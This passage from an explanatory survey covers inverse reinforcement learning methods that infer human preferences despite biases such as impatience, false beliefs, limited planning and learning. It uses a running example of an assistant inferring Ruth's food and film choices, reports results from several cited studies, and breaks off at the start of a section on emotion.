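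Giving in to temptation can reveal a lot about a person's preferences. Suppose Ruth messages the assistant from the station to say she'll have salad, then buys a doughnut. If we ignore noise, and the doughnut is still worth 6 and k is still 1, her message implies that the salad is worth more than 8, and her purchase implies that it is worth less than 12. A detour would raise the lower limit to 10. But if k is 3, the upper limit rises to 24, so the assistant has to infer her impatience and her preferences together.

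### What the restaurant model infers

Evans and colleagues define each candidate person by how much the person values each restaurant, their beliefs about which ones are open, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a value for k and an amount of noise. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is most tempting up close.

They applied the model to the walker who sets out for a vegetarian café and ends up in a doughnut shop. If the walker knows the area, the model yields two explanations: the walker chooses very erratically, or is naive. A naive walker must value the café more than the doughnuts, because they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

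The walker who takes a detour to the café is harder to explain. The longer route passes a noodle shop, which is closed. The walker may be avoiding the doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was shut. The model allows for both explanations, and for random error in the walker's choice.

In a third scenario, the same person made three trips. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and one took the detour to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model that held valuations fixed inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

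Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier trips to the café. This group rated giving in to temptation the most plausible explanation of the doughnut trip, and avoiding temptation the most plausible explanation of the detour. Another 71 people saw one trip without this background and wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked those two higher. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% (±7 points) thought the person preferred the café.

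The judges were almost evenly split in the last result, so it supports the model mainly by showing that people do not just count visits. None of the experiments could show that the model or the judges were right, because the walkers were invented. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority.

### What stays hidden even with the right discounting

Knowing exactly how a person discounts future rewards still leaves an important gap in what an AI system can infer about their preferences. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate explain this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so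 it beats staying home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way because the plan looks equally good at every step.

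Suppose an assistant knows that someone is naive and that k is 1, and it sees them buy a membership and go home. The following two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, even with Boltzmann noise.

| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Benefits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In both cases, buying is worth 1 at the start and exercising is worth −1 once the person is a member. But if the assistant gives later rewards their full weight, it should get the first person to the gym, since the full plan is worth 13, and let the second person go home with the card.

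Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. For any reward function that a person who discounts hyperbolically might have, another produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. Even unlimited data on the person's behaviour therefore cannot distinguish the two. This holds in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, provided the two forms of discounting weigh the next step differently.

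The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a bias and then remove it, because removing impatience means working out what the person would do if they discounted the future differently. To work that out, the assistant needs further assumptions about what people can want. The restaurant model attaches rewards only to restaurants, which rules out explaining a walk by the walker's liking for a particular street. Similarly, an assistant for the gym-goer could assume that nobody values a membership card for its own sake, though a few people might.

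### False beliefs about how things work

People can also plan well with a wrong picture of the world. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) treats a person's mistakes as sensible actions in the world as that person imagines it. The method first infers what someone believes about the effects of their actions from how they act in tasks with known goals. It then uses those beliefs to infer their intent in new tasks.

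The calculation is the Bellman equation with one change. It averages over the states the person expects to follow an action, rather than the states that would really follow it. The program adjusts those expectations until the observed actions become as likely as possible.

This lets Ruth's assistant detect her mistake about the grocer. If she says she is going out for milk and walks past the grocer's street to a distant supermarket, the assistant can infer from her stated goal that she thinks the grocer has shut. It can then reconsider why she buys doughnuts at the same hour.

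One known task is usually not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. A program that has seen someone walk towards only one target could explain every step by assuming the person thinks any step leads there. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain movements in different directions. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs to outcomes that some available action could really produce, which helped when the person's beliefs were not too far from reality.

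Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated people moving around a grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumed that these people knew the controls and failed to recover what they wanted. It succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs about the controls instead. Learning the rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues link this worse result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

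Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. They played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed. The program treated each key press as a request for the movement the player expected, and chose the control that would come closest to producing it. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

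The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. The study didn't compare it with a program that simply slowed the craft down, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from accounting for the players' beliefs. The method also assumes that those beliefs stay fixed, but players will probably learn from repeated crashes.

### Plans that fail

Someone with accurate beliefs can still fail by not planning far enough. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled a person who searches for a plan until a limited budget runs out, carries out the part they have, and then plans again from wherever they are. The budget varies at random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. The search itself is imperfect too:

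P(explore state s next) ∝ exp(−f(s) / τ)

Here f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the cost from s to the goal, and τ sets how random the search is. The person usually considers promising states first, but not always.

To infer the goal, a program keeps a large collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and the partial plan the person might be following:

1. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the person has reached the end of it or departed from it.
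2. It gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the person's latest move.
3. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it replaces the unlikely ones with copies and variations of the likely ones. It can also bring back a goal it had dropped.

The program therefore doesn't need to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

In one test, an agent moved through a maze to collect one of three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. When the agent turned back for a second key, the program changed its answer to a gem behind two doors. A Boltzmann model changed its answer more slowly, because it treats turning back as an ordinary slip. Over ten paths, the program's answers correlated at 0.89 with the average answers of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

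The accuracy results are more mixed. The table shows how often each method's top answer was right three quarters of the way along a path.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model given the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Maze with gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Network intrusion | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

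The scores of 0.33 and 0.05 are no better than guessing. The Boltzmann model usually ran out of time because it had to calculate the value of a huge number of states. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focused its calculations on the states that would appear in the paths, the Boltzmann model beat the limited planner in every task at this stage, though it often did worse earlier. No real observer knows those states in advance, so the limited planner's advantage is partly that it makes the calculation feasible. The imperfect paths also came from the same kind of planner the program assumed. On paths from five real people, the program's accuracy was 0.79 in the maze and 0.73 in the spelling task.

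Ruth can forget the soup in her fridge, which is a failure of planning, or point at the wrong tray, which is a failure of execution. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the limited planner to allow for both, and for a third kind of mistake in which the person temporarily confuses the goal with something similar. For example, someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" might aim for "paer".

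In one experiment, people watched an agent move through mazes or stack lettered blocks to spell a word, and judged its most likely goal at several points. In one maze, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors to the red gem and got stuck. Viewers recognised its goal as soon as it opened the first door, although it could no longer succeed. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. When the agent stacked "paer", viewers inferred that it meant to spell "pear", but the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because the agent could spell it in fewer moves from there.

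The full model's answers correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 viewers in the mazes and at 0.86 with those of 27 viewers in the spelling task. In the mazes, models with only action errors did slightly better than the full model on paths that contained only action errors. In the spelling task, the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves.

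Leaving out a kind of error hurt the model's accuracy most when that error occurred. A model without action errors did badly on slips in the maze, and one with only action errors did badly on failed plans. Alanqary and colleagues also found that people could identify a goal without being able to describe the mistake. Viewers of the spelling task noticed 70% of the mistakes, but correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time.

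### What a person overlooked

A driver may have accurate beliefs about ice but fail to consider the patch ahead. Banerjee and colleagues modelled this as a choice about what to include in a simplified picture of the road, which they call a construal. A driver who wants to overtake needs to consider the car in front and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked on the verge. The probability that a driver uses construal C in situation s is

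P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(C))

The driver makes the best plan, π_C, for a simplified picture containing only the objects in C, and then follows it on the real road. V(s, π_C) is how well the driver would do there with that plan. |C| is the number of objects in C, which stands for the effort of considering them. H(C) represents habits of attention, with a weight for each kind of object. A weight of −10 for ice makes the driver less likely to consider each patch.

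The observer sees the driving but not the construal. For any set of habits, it can add up the probability of the driving under every possible construal, weighted by how likely a driver with those habits would be to use that construal. It then chooses the habits that make the observed driving most likely.

In the simulated task with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, a driver with a weight of −10 drove over the first patch of ice but not the second. With a weight of −100, the driver drove over both. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different weights and estimated those weights from 125 journeys each. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but not the weight for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers tended to consider parked cars whatever their habits, which made the habit hard to infer from their driving.

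Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not make up for the missing attention. Banerjee and colleagues gave it the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the amount of noise and the discount. The real driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal.

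They then placed 215 simulated drivers, each attending to one other vehicle at a time, in ten recorded scenes of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. From 80 journeys per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, the method recovered three habits related to how other vehicles moved.

It recovered the habits of simulated drivers only, so this shows that the calculation works on realistic roads but not whether it works on people. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the driver's reward function and the list of possible habits, and that the driver keeps the same construal for the whole journey. A real driver who notices the ice halfway across would break that last assumption.

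### How far ahead people look

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that people look only a certain distance ahead and that this distance changes with the situation. Their method, SC-AIRL, infers both this distance and the reward function from recordings of real people. It builds on Fu and colleagues' AIRL, which trains a policy network against a discriminator.

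SC-AIRL learns three things for each participant:

- **A shared reward function** represents what the person wants, however far ahead they look.
- **A policy for each depth** adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for crossing a road, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps for driving, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.
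- **A router** gives each depth a probability that depends on the current situation.

The predicted behaviour is a mixture of the policies:

P(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

Here h is the depth, p(h | s) is the router's probability for it, and π_h is the policy for that depth. The program first trains the reward function and all the policies, giving each depth equal weight. It then freezes them and trains the router so that the model gives the participant's actions the highest possible probability. The model predicted actions less well when all three were trained together.

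The data came from two games. In one, 52 participants had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads without being hit. In the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a three-lane highway before running out of fuel. Kim and colleagues tested each method on maps and traffic scenarios left out of training. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the participant's actual action.

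| Method | Pedestrian crossing | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| A mixture of depths fixed for each attempt | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL was the most accurate of the methods that learn a reward function. In the crossing game, a version with one fixed depth achieved most of SC-AIRL's gain over standard AIRL. Letting the depth change from moment to moment mattered more on the highway.

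Behaviour cloning was more accurate in both games, as expected, since it trains directly on participants' actions. When the methods played the games, SC-AIRL came slightly closer to each participant's success rate. Its average gap was 17.8 percentage points in the crossing game (19.0 for cloning) and 11.9 in the highway game (14.1 for cloning). Kim and colleagues didn't test whether their reward functions stay useful when circumstances change, and they don't treat them as the participants' true ones or as transferable to environments that work differently.

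The learned rewards partly separate what people want from what they do. Kim and colleagues sorted moments in the crossing game into ten kinds by whether the participant was on the road and how close the cars were. The reward function favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often in six. This fits someone who wants to cross but has to let cars pass. But standard AIRL learned the same preference, and the two methods' reward functions had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. Limiting foresight improved the predictions more clearly than it changed the inferred rewards.

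It is also unclear how closely the inferred depth matches real foresight. If a policy's estimate of later rewards were perfect, explicitly adding up more steps would make no difference on average, so the depth partly reflects how good those estimates are. Kim and colleagues call the depth a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence by comparing the inferred depths with questionnaires. In the crossing game, participants with higher anxiety scores showed less variation in depth (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033). The correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.108) when the researchers controlled for how well people played. The correlation also depended on how long they trained the router. It was −0.13 after 250 training steps, −0.295 after the 500 they selected for good predictions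 and consistent results, and −0.34 after 10,000, by which point the router predicted new behaviour less well.

The results for impulsivity differed between the two games. With performance controlled, more impulsive participants shifted towards greater depth near other cars on the highway (0.423, p = 0.003). In the crossing game they shifted towards shallower depth, though not significantly (−0.245, p = 0.080). Kim and colleagues note that in both games these participants shifted in the same direction as everyone else, but further. However, the highway measure was inconsistent across repeated training runs, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.28. These links justify studying the measure further, but they are too fragile to show that it captures a person's foresight.

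### The cost of naming each bias

All these methods require a researcher to name the failing in advance. Suppose a driver crosses a patch of ice. The driver may have overlooked it, may believe the tyres will grip, or may not be looking far enough ahead to see the parked cars beyond it. A method that allows for only one of these failings will tend to explain all three cases that way. An assistant using that method would then give the wrong help, such as pointing out ice the driver has already seen.

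People have several failings at once, and a model that includes them all grows quickly. If each of five failings can have ten strengths, there are 100,000 planners to consider for every reward function. This is one reason some researchers try to learn the planner from data instead of writing it by hand.

A longer list of explanations also makes each observation less informative. Suppose Ruth's assistant starts with three equally likely explanations: she loves doughnuts, she prefers salad but gives in to temptation, or she prefers salad but thinks the grocer has shut. If temptation and false belief both predict a doughnut on 80% of evenings, a hundred evenings will still almost rule out the first explanation but leave the other two equally likely. The assistant could distinguish them by telling Ruth that the grocer is open until nine and watching where she goes, but it would have no reason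 to try this if its list didn't include false belief.

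## Learning a person's errors from data

Ruth's assistant could learn from examples how she turns wants into actions, instead of listing her failings in advance. Suppose on 20 evenings she messages from the station to say she wants salad, and on 16 of them she comes home with a doughnut. The assistant can estimate that Ruth buys a doughnut on 80% of the evenings when she wants salad, without knowing whether the cause is temptation, forgetfulness or a false belief. On evenings when she sends no message, the assistant can use this figure in Bayes' rule in place of the 27% that the Boltzmann model gave.

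To do this, the assistant has to assume that Ruth's messages are true and that she decides the same way when she doesn't send a message. Every method that learns a person's errors needs some such assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies.

Some methods assume the type of limitation and learn only its details. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory and infers from a person's actions how their memory fails. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar approach to attention, in which finding things out takes effort and the observer infers how much, together with the reward function. Other researchers have tried to learn the whole planner.

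### Training a network to plan like the person

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and returns the probability of each move in each square. Its layers imitate the repeated updates by which an ordinary planner works out how valuable each square is. The network is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change to any input or internal setting would affect the output. The program can therefore make two kinds of adjustment:

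- If it knows the rewards, it adjusts the network until the predicted moves match the person's. This learns the planner.
- If it has a trained network, it adjusts the rewards until the predicted moves match. This infers the reward function.

Adjusting the planner network and the rewards together from a random start can go badly wrong, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its opposite. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tried two ways of ruling out the bad explanations. The first algorithm learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second has no known rewards, so it assumes instead that the person is close to rational. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards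 together to fit 8,000 tasks.

The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people included a perfect planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two planners who misjudged where their moves would take them, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without, making twelve in all. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly with the reward function it inferred and measuring what fraction of the largest possible true reward the plan earned.

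| Method | Reward earned, average of all twelve | Reward earned, perfect planner only | Correct predictions of the perfect planner's moves on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner learned from a near-rational start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
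| Planner learned from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation that assumes no bias | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner raised the average score by 7 to 10 points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues consider this gain small compared with the accuracy lost by using a neural network, which only approximates planning. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score for the perfect planner rose to 98.1%. The exact calculation also beat both learning algorithms on all five biased people without noise, although it made no allowance for their biases. Its average was poor because it failed badly on some of the noisy people, with scores as low as 8.7%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, until neural planners improve, AI systems will need a middle ground between learning from data and using what we already know about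 human biases.

The scoring also favoured simple assumptions, because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where it is, and knowing that is enough to earn nearly the maximum. A test that depended on the smaller rewards might have favoured the learned planners more.

The random start gave the best predictions of the perfect planner's moves but recovered almost nothing of its reward. The inferred rewards worked well with the network but were useless with any other planner. This result is an empirical example of Christiano's point that a better model of behaviour need not be a better model of what someone wants.

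The known-reward assumption is most credible for games, experiments and errands, where someone has set or stated the goal. Applying the learnt planner to a different type of task is harder to justify because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people probably have different biases in different areas. Ruth may be sensible about buying milk, so an assistant that learnt her planner from those trips would learn nothing about her weakness for doughnuts. The near-rational assumption suits a competent driver better than someone who gives in to temptation on 80% of evenings.

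### Learning the reward directly

A program with enough examples of known rewards may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer the reward function directly from behaviour. They reran the grid test with 5,000 training tasks. For all twelve simulated people, the network came close to the maximum and did at least as well as the planner learned from known rewards. The researchers suspect that the older method loses accuracy because it has to approximate the planner and then search backwards through the approximation. If so, the gains in 2019 were modest more because of how the method used the data than because of limits in the data.

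This approach can also learn from behaviour that doesn't try to achieve the goal. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations showed only an arm reaching towards the target, like someone pointing. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on average, where 0 means the object was as far from the target as when it started and 1 means it was at the target. A policy trained on the true rewards averaged 0.90, and methods that imitate the demonstrations or assume they are near-optimal made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, demonstrations that consistently aimed for the wrong place did little harm if the network could infer the right place from the wrong one.

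The network needed a lot of labelled data, usually 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. On the carrying task, with a harder type of demonstration, it scored 0.78 with the full data and 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labels each. When the labels didn't cover every situation a policy might reach, the network sometimes assigned high rewards to the wrong situations, which the policy then pursued.

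Schwarzer and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem by assuming that the training rewards are correct and that people behave the same way during training and use. In a simulator, the rewards are correct because a programmer wrote them. With shoppers, someone would have to find out what thousands of them really wanted. If every purchase were labeled as a true preference, the network would learn to treat purchases that way too.

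### Treating errors as habits

Most people have no such library, but they do repeat their choices. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days running. Even if an observer knows that the person only wants to get to work, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day. It treats each departure from the best route as an independent random error, so earlier choices don't affect the prediction.

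Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the total reward that a person following policy π can expect. Policies with a higher J(π) are more probable, and a person keeps the same policy over time. Each time the observer sees the person take route A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of every policy that favours that route, so after four days of this the observer expects to see it again. The observer doesn't need to know whether the person likes the trees on route A or has never looked at a map.

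The number of possible policies is enormous, so the calculation needs an approximation:

1. A neural network takes the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list produces a different policy.
2. Training rewards the network for policies that perform well and for variety among them. This step uses the known reward function and no human data.
3. The program draws 50,000 policies and simulates an episode with each.
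4. A second network learns from these episodes to predict the next action from everything the simulated person has done so far.

They tested it on recordings, each about three minutes long, of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance in all three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on other recordings of people playing in the same kitchens.

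Part of that result came from predicting inaction, because players spent most of their time standing still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those moments out, the Boltzmann model improved but was still the least accurate of the three, and the new model was slightly less accurate than cloning.

Laidlaw and Dragan also used the model to train artificial teammates. In all three kitchens, these worked better with a simulated human partner than teammates trained with the Boltzmann model did. Teammates that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, so the improvement probably came more from practising with varied partners than from adapting to a particular one. The researchers suggest that the teammates with memory may simply have been harder to train.

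They knew the reward function throughout and left reward inference to later work. Ruth's case shows what might change. Suppose she has one of two habits, buying doughnuts on 90% of evenings or salad on 90%. With β = 1 and the earlier rewards per evening, the doughnut habit has a probability of 0.83 if she likes doughnuts (θ₁) and 0.31 if she prefers salad (θ₂). Three doughnuts make the habit almost certain and raise the probability of θ₁ from 0.5 to 0.73. That probability stays at 0.73 even after a hundred evenings, because more doughnuts only confirm the habit. The ordinary model had reached 0.97 after three doughnuts and passed 0.9999 after a hundred evenings.

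This protection depends heavily on β. J includes all future rewards, so if we count ten evenings instead of one, a salad-lover with the doughnut habit loses so much reward that the limit rises to 0.9997. This assumes that habits are rarer when they lose people more reward, which is credible for a slightly longer walk or a clumsy way of carrying onions but doubtful for smoking. Laidlaw and Dragan accept that the model may fail for people who are very far from optimal.

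### Comparing people who want the same thing

If several people pursue the same goal, their differences may reveal their errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) models each person as imperfect in two ways. Person i acts on a reward function r + ε_i, where r is the true reward and ε_i is that person's bias, and follows it with precision β_i. The program estimates r and everyone's ε_i and β_i together, and people with a higher β_i have more influence on the estimate of r. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes other methods that fit only β, either to each type of feedback or to each annotator's expertise.

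Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats all the demonstrations as one expert's work, so its policy can do only as well as the average demonstrator. In grid tasks with five simulated demonstrators, estimating their biases and precision improved performance by 30% on average. In Lunar Lander, with three noisy and biased demonstrators, a policy learned using these estimates scored 28% more than the best demonstrator, while a comparable method without the estimates scored 32% less.

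The test with human data shows less about human error. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined a trained program's play with recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games. Adding the recordings raised their method's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert, but made little difference to the comparable method. However, the recordings came from web browsers and differed from the simulator in colour and timing, so the method may have been correcting for those differences as much as for the players' errors.

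The data can't determine how much of a person's behaviour belongs to the shared reward and how much to their own bias. For any δ,

r + ε_i = (r + δ) + (ε_i − δ)

The right-hand side changes everyone's bias and the group's goal but predicts the same behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large biases. They prove that the true reward is among the best-fitting answers, but not that the program will find it.

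Suppose a program infers where a landing pad is from where three pilots aim, by assuming that their biases are as small as possible. If they aim 2 metres left, 1 metre left and 3 metres right of the pad's centre, the program places the centre at the average of the three points, which is correct. If all three forget the wind and aim 2 metres left, the program places the centre 2 metres too far left and concludes that nobody is biased.

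The method therefore assumes that people share a goal and that their biases are small and mostly cancel out. Both assumptions are plausible for landing a spacecraft, but they would fail in Ruth's corner shop, where customers want different things and the window tempts most of them in the same direction.

### When the person is still learning

All these methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. But Ruth might join a film service without knowing which genres she enjoys, and choose differently as she finds out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still discovering them, and how to help that person, in problems with a single repeated choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* extends this work to longer tasks and examines what an observer who sees only the choices can ever learn.

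The paper first assumes that the person is a no-regret learner, and it measures their regret against the best fixed choice:

regret after T choices = T × R(best option) − total reward of the options chosen

This total has to grow more slowly than T. For example, if Ruth's regret is at most √T, she loses an average of at most 0.1 per film over 100 films and 0.01 over 10,000.

An observer can find such a person's best option simply by predicting at each step that they prefer whatever they chose last. An observer who acts on this prediction copies the person's choices one step late. The paper proves that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the person's own.

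The sizes of the rewards can be impossible to learn from behaviour. Suppose Ruth watches only thrillers from the first evening. She has no regret if a thriller is worth 1 to her and other films nothing, and she also has none if she enjoys every genre equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least half the distance between the two reward functions in one of them. The total error can therefore grow in proportion to T, whatever the algorithm.

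The paper then considers a learner who converges to Boltzmann choice. At every step, this person follows the Boltzmann model using their current estimate of each reward, and the estimates approach the truth over time. With N(a) as the number of times the person has chosen a, the observer can estimate the difference between two rewards:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log(N(a) / N(b))

The table separates what the paper proves from what it conjectures. "Possible" means that some method can make the average error shrink towards zero.

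| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Learner converging to Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann choice probabilities | Proved impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The sizes of the rewards, up to a constant | Proved impossible in general | Proved possible |

The last column lists identifying the best option as a conjecture because the open question is how quickly it can be done. Anyone who knows the sizes of the rewards also knows which is largest, but the proved limit on the error applies only once the person has tried every option, and it gets worse if they rarely choose one of them. The conjectured limits would not depend on how rarely the person chooses any option.

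### A hundred films

Suppose Ruth watches 100 films and β is 1. She spends the first 20 trying things out.

| | Thrillers | Comedies | Documentaries | Thrillers' lead over comedies | Thrillers' lead over documentaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 films | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Next 80 films | 53 | 24 | 3 | 0.79 | 2.87 |
| All 100 films | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

If the service assumes only that Ruth is a no-regret learner, it can recommend another thriller. With the Boltzmann assumption, it can also infer that it should recommend comedies if it loses the rights to its thrillers, and that Ruth will mind that change much less than a switch to documentaries.

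Her early experiments make her seem to like documentaries more than she does. The formula uses all 100 films, so this distortion fades only as she watches more. The service could ignore the first 20 films, but the titles don't show when she stopped experimenting. Estimates based on rare choices are also unreliable. If she had watched a thriller instead of one of the three later documentaries, the lead of 2.87 would have been 3.30.

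The Boltzmann assumption is credible if Ruth chooses freely, knows her options and picks the less appealing ones in proportion to how much she likes them. It fails if she watches comedies because she wants a change after two thrillers, or because her sister is visiting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that the Boltzmann model describes imperfect choice rather than exploration, so the paper has to assume separately that the person's estimates improve.

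### Using the way a person explores

The impossible entries in the table apply when the observer knows only that the person's regret is low. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that an observer who also knows the person's rule for exploring can do better. One common rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average reward so far, then picks the option with the highest total. With rewards between 0 and 1 and T choices in all, the bonus for an option tried n times is √(2 log T / n).

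Suppose Ruth follows this rule over 1,000 films and returns to comedies after watching 20 comedies and 80 thrillers. The two scores must be about equal at that moment. The bonus is 0.83 for comedies and 0.42 for thrillers, so the service can infer, without seeing any ratings, that thrillers have been about 0.42 better on average.

Under some learning rules, a person's choices don't show how much worse the other options are. If Ruth picks films at random for a month and then watches only her favourite genre, she can still be a no-regret learner, but her choices look the same whether the other genres were nearly as good or terrible. Even under a helpful rule, the error in estimating an option's value can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of times she tries it. A quick learner soon abandons poor options, so she reveals little about how poor they are. Guo and colleagues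 found methods that come as close to this limit as possible for two families of rules.

These results are about inferring the true rewards, but Ruth acts on what she currently believes. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer those beliefs. If two bad comedies have put her off the genre, their method aims to recover her low opinion of comedies, not how much she would enjoy a good one. It works for a family of rules under which a person chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on how good each option seems and how uncertain the person is about it. The observer works backward from these probabilities to find how much better one option seems to the person than another.

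The early choices that distorted the previous estimate are the most useful ones here. While Ruth is trying several genres, a small change in her opinion noticeably changes how often she picks each. Once she watches almost only thrillers, very different opinions of comedies lead to nearly the same choices. A tiny error in estimating the probabilities of her choices can then cause a large error in her inferred beliefs.

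Petriconi and colleagues tested the method on simulated learners that chose among four options. The observer knew how uncertain the learners were at the start and how much rewards varied. In the test where it had to estimate the probabilities from choices alone, the learners updated their beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. A film service could collect that many choices from an automated buyer, but to collect them from Ruth, it would need her to watch at least 500 films without changing her mind about any genre.

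## When emotion drives the action

A film service that needs 500 choices to learn someone's fixed preferences will have trouble with Ruth, whose preferences may change between the station and the corner shop. She buys different food when she is hungry, stressed or worried, and those purchases go into the same record as all the others. To learn from them, an assistant needs to know how her feelings affected what she bought.

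### Three ways a feeling can sell a doughnut

A feeling can change what a person wants at that moment, as hunger, anger and craving do. It can change how they weigh their options and how far ahead they look, as fear and stress can. It can also change what they believe. If e stands for the person's emotional or bodily state, the Boltzmann model becomes

P(a | s, e) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a; R_e, k_e, b_e))

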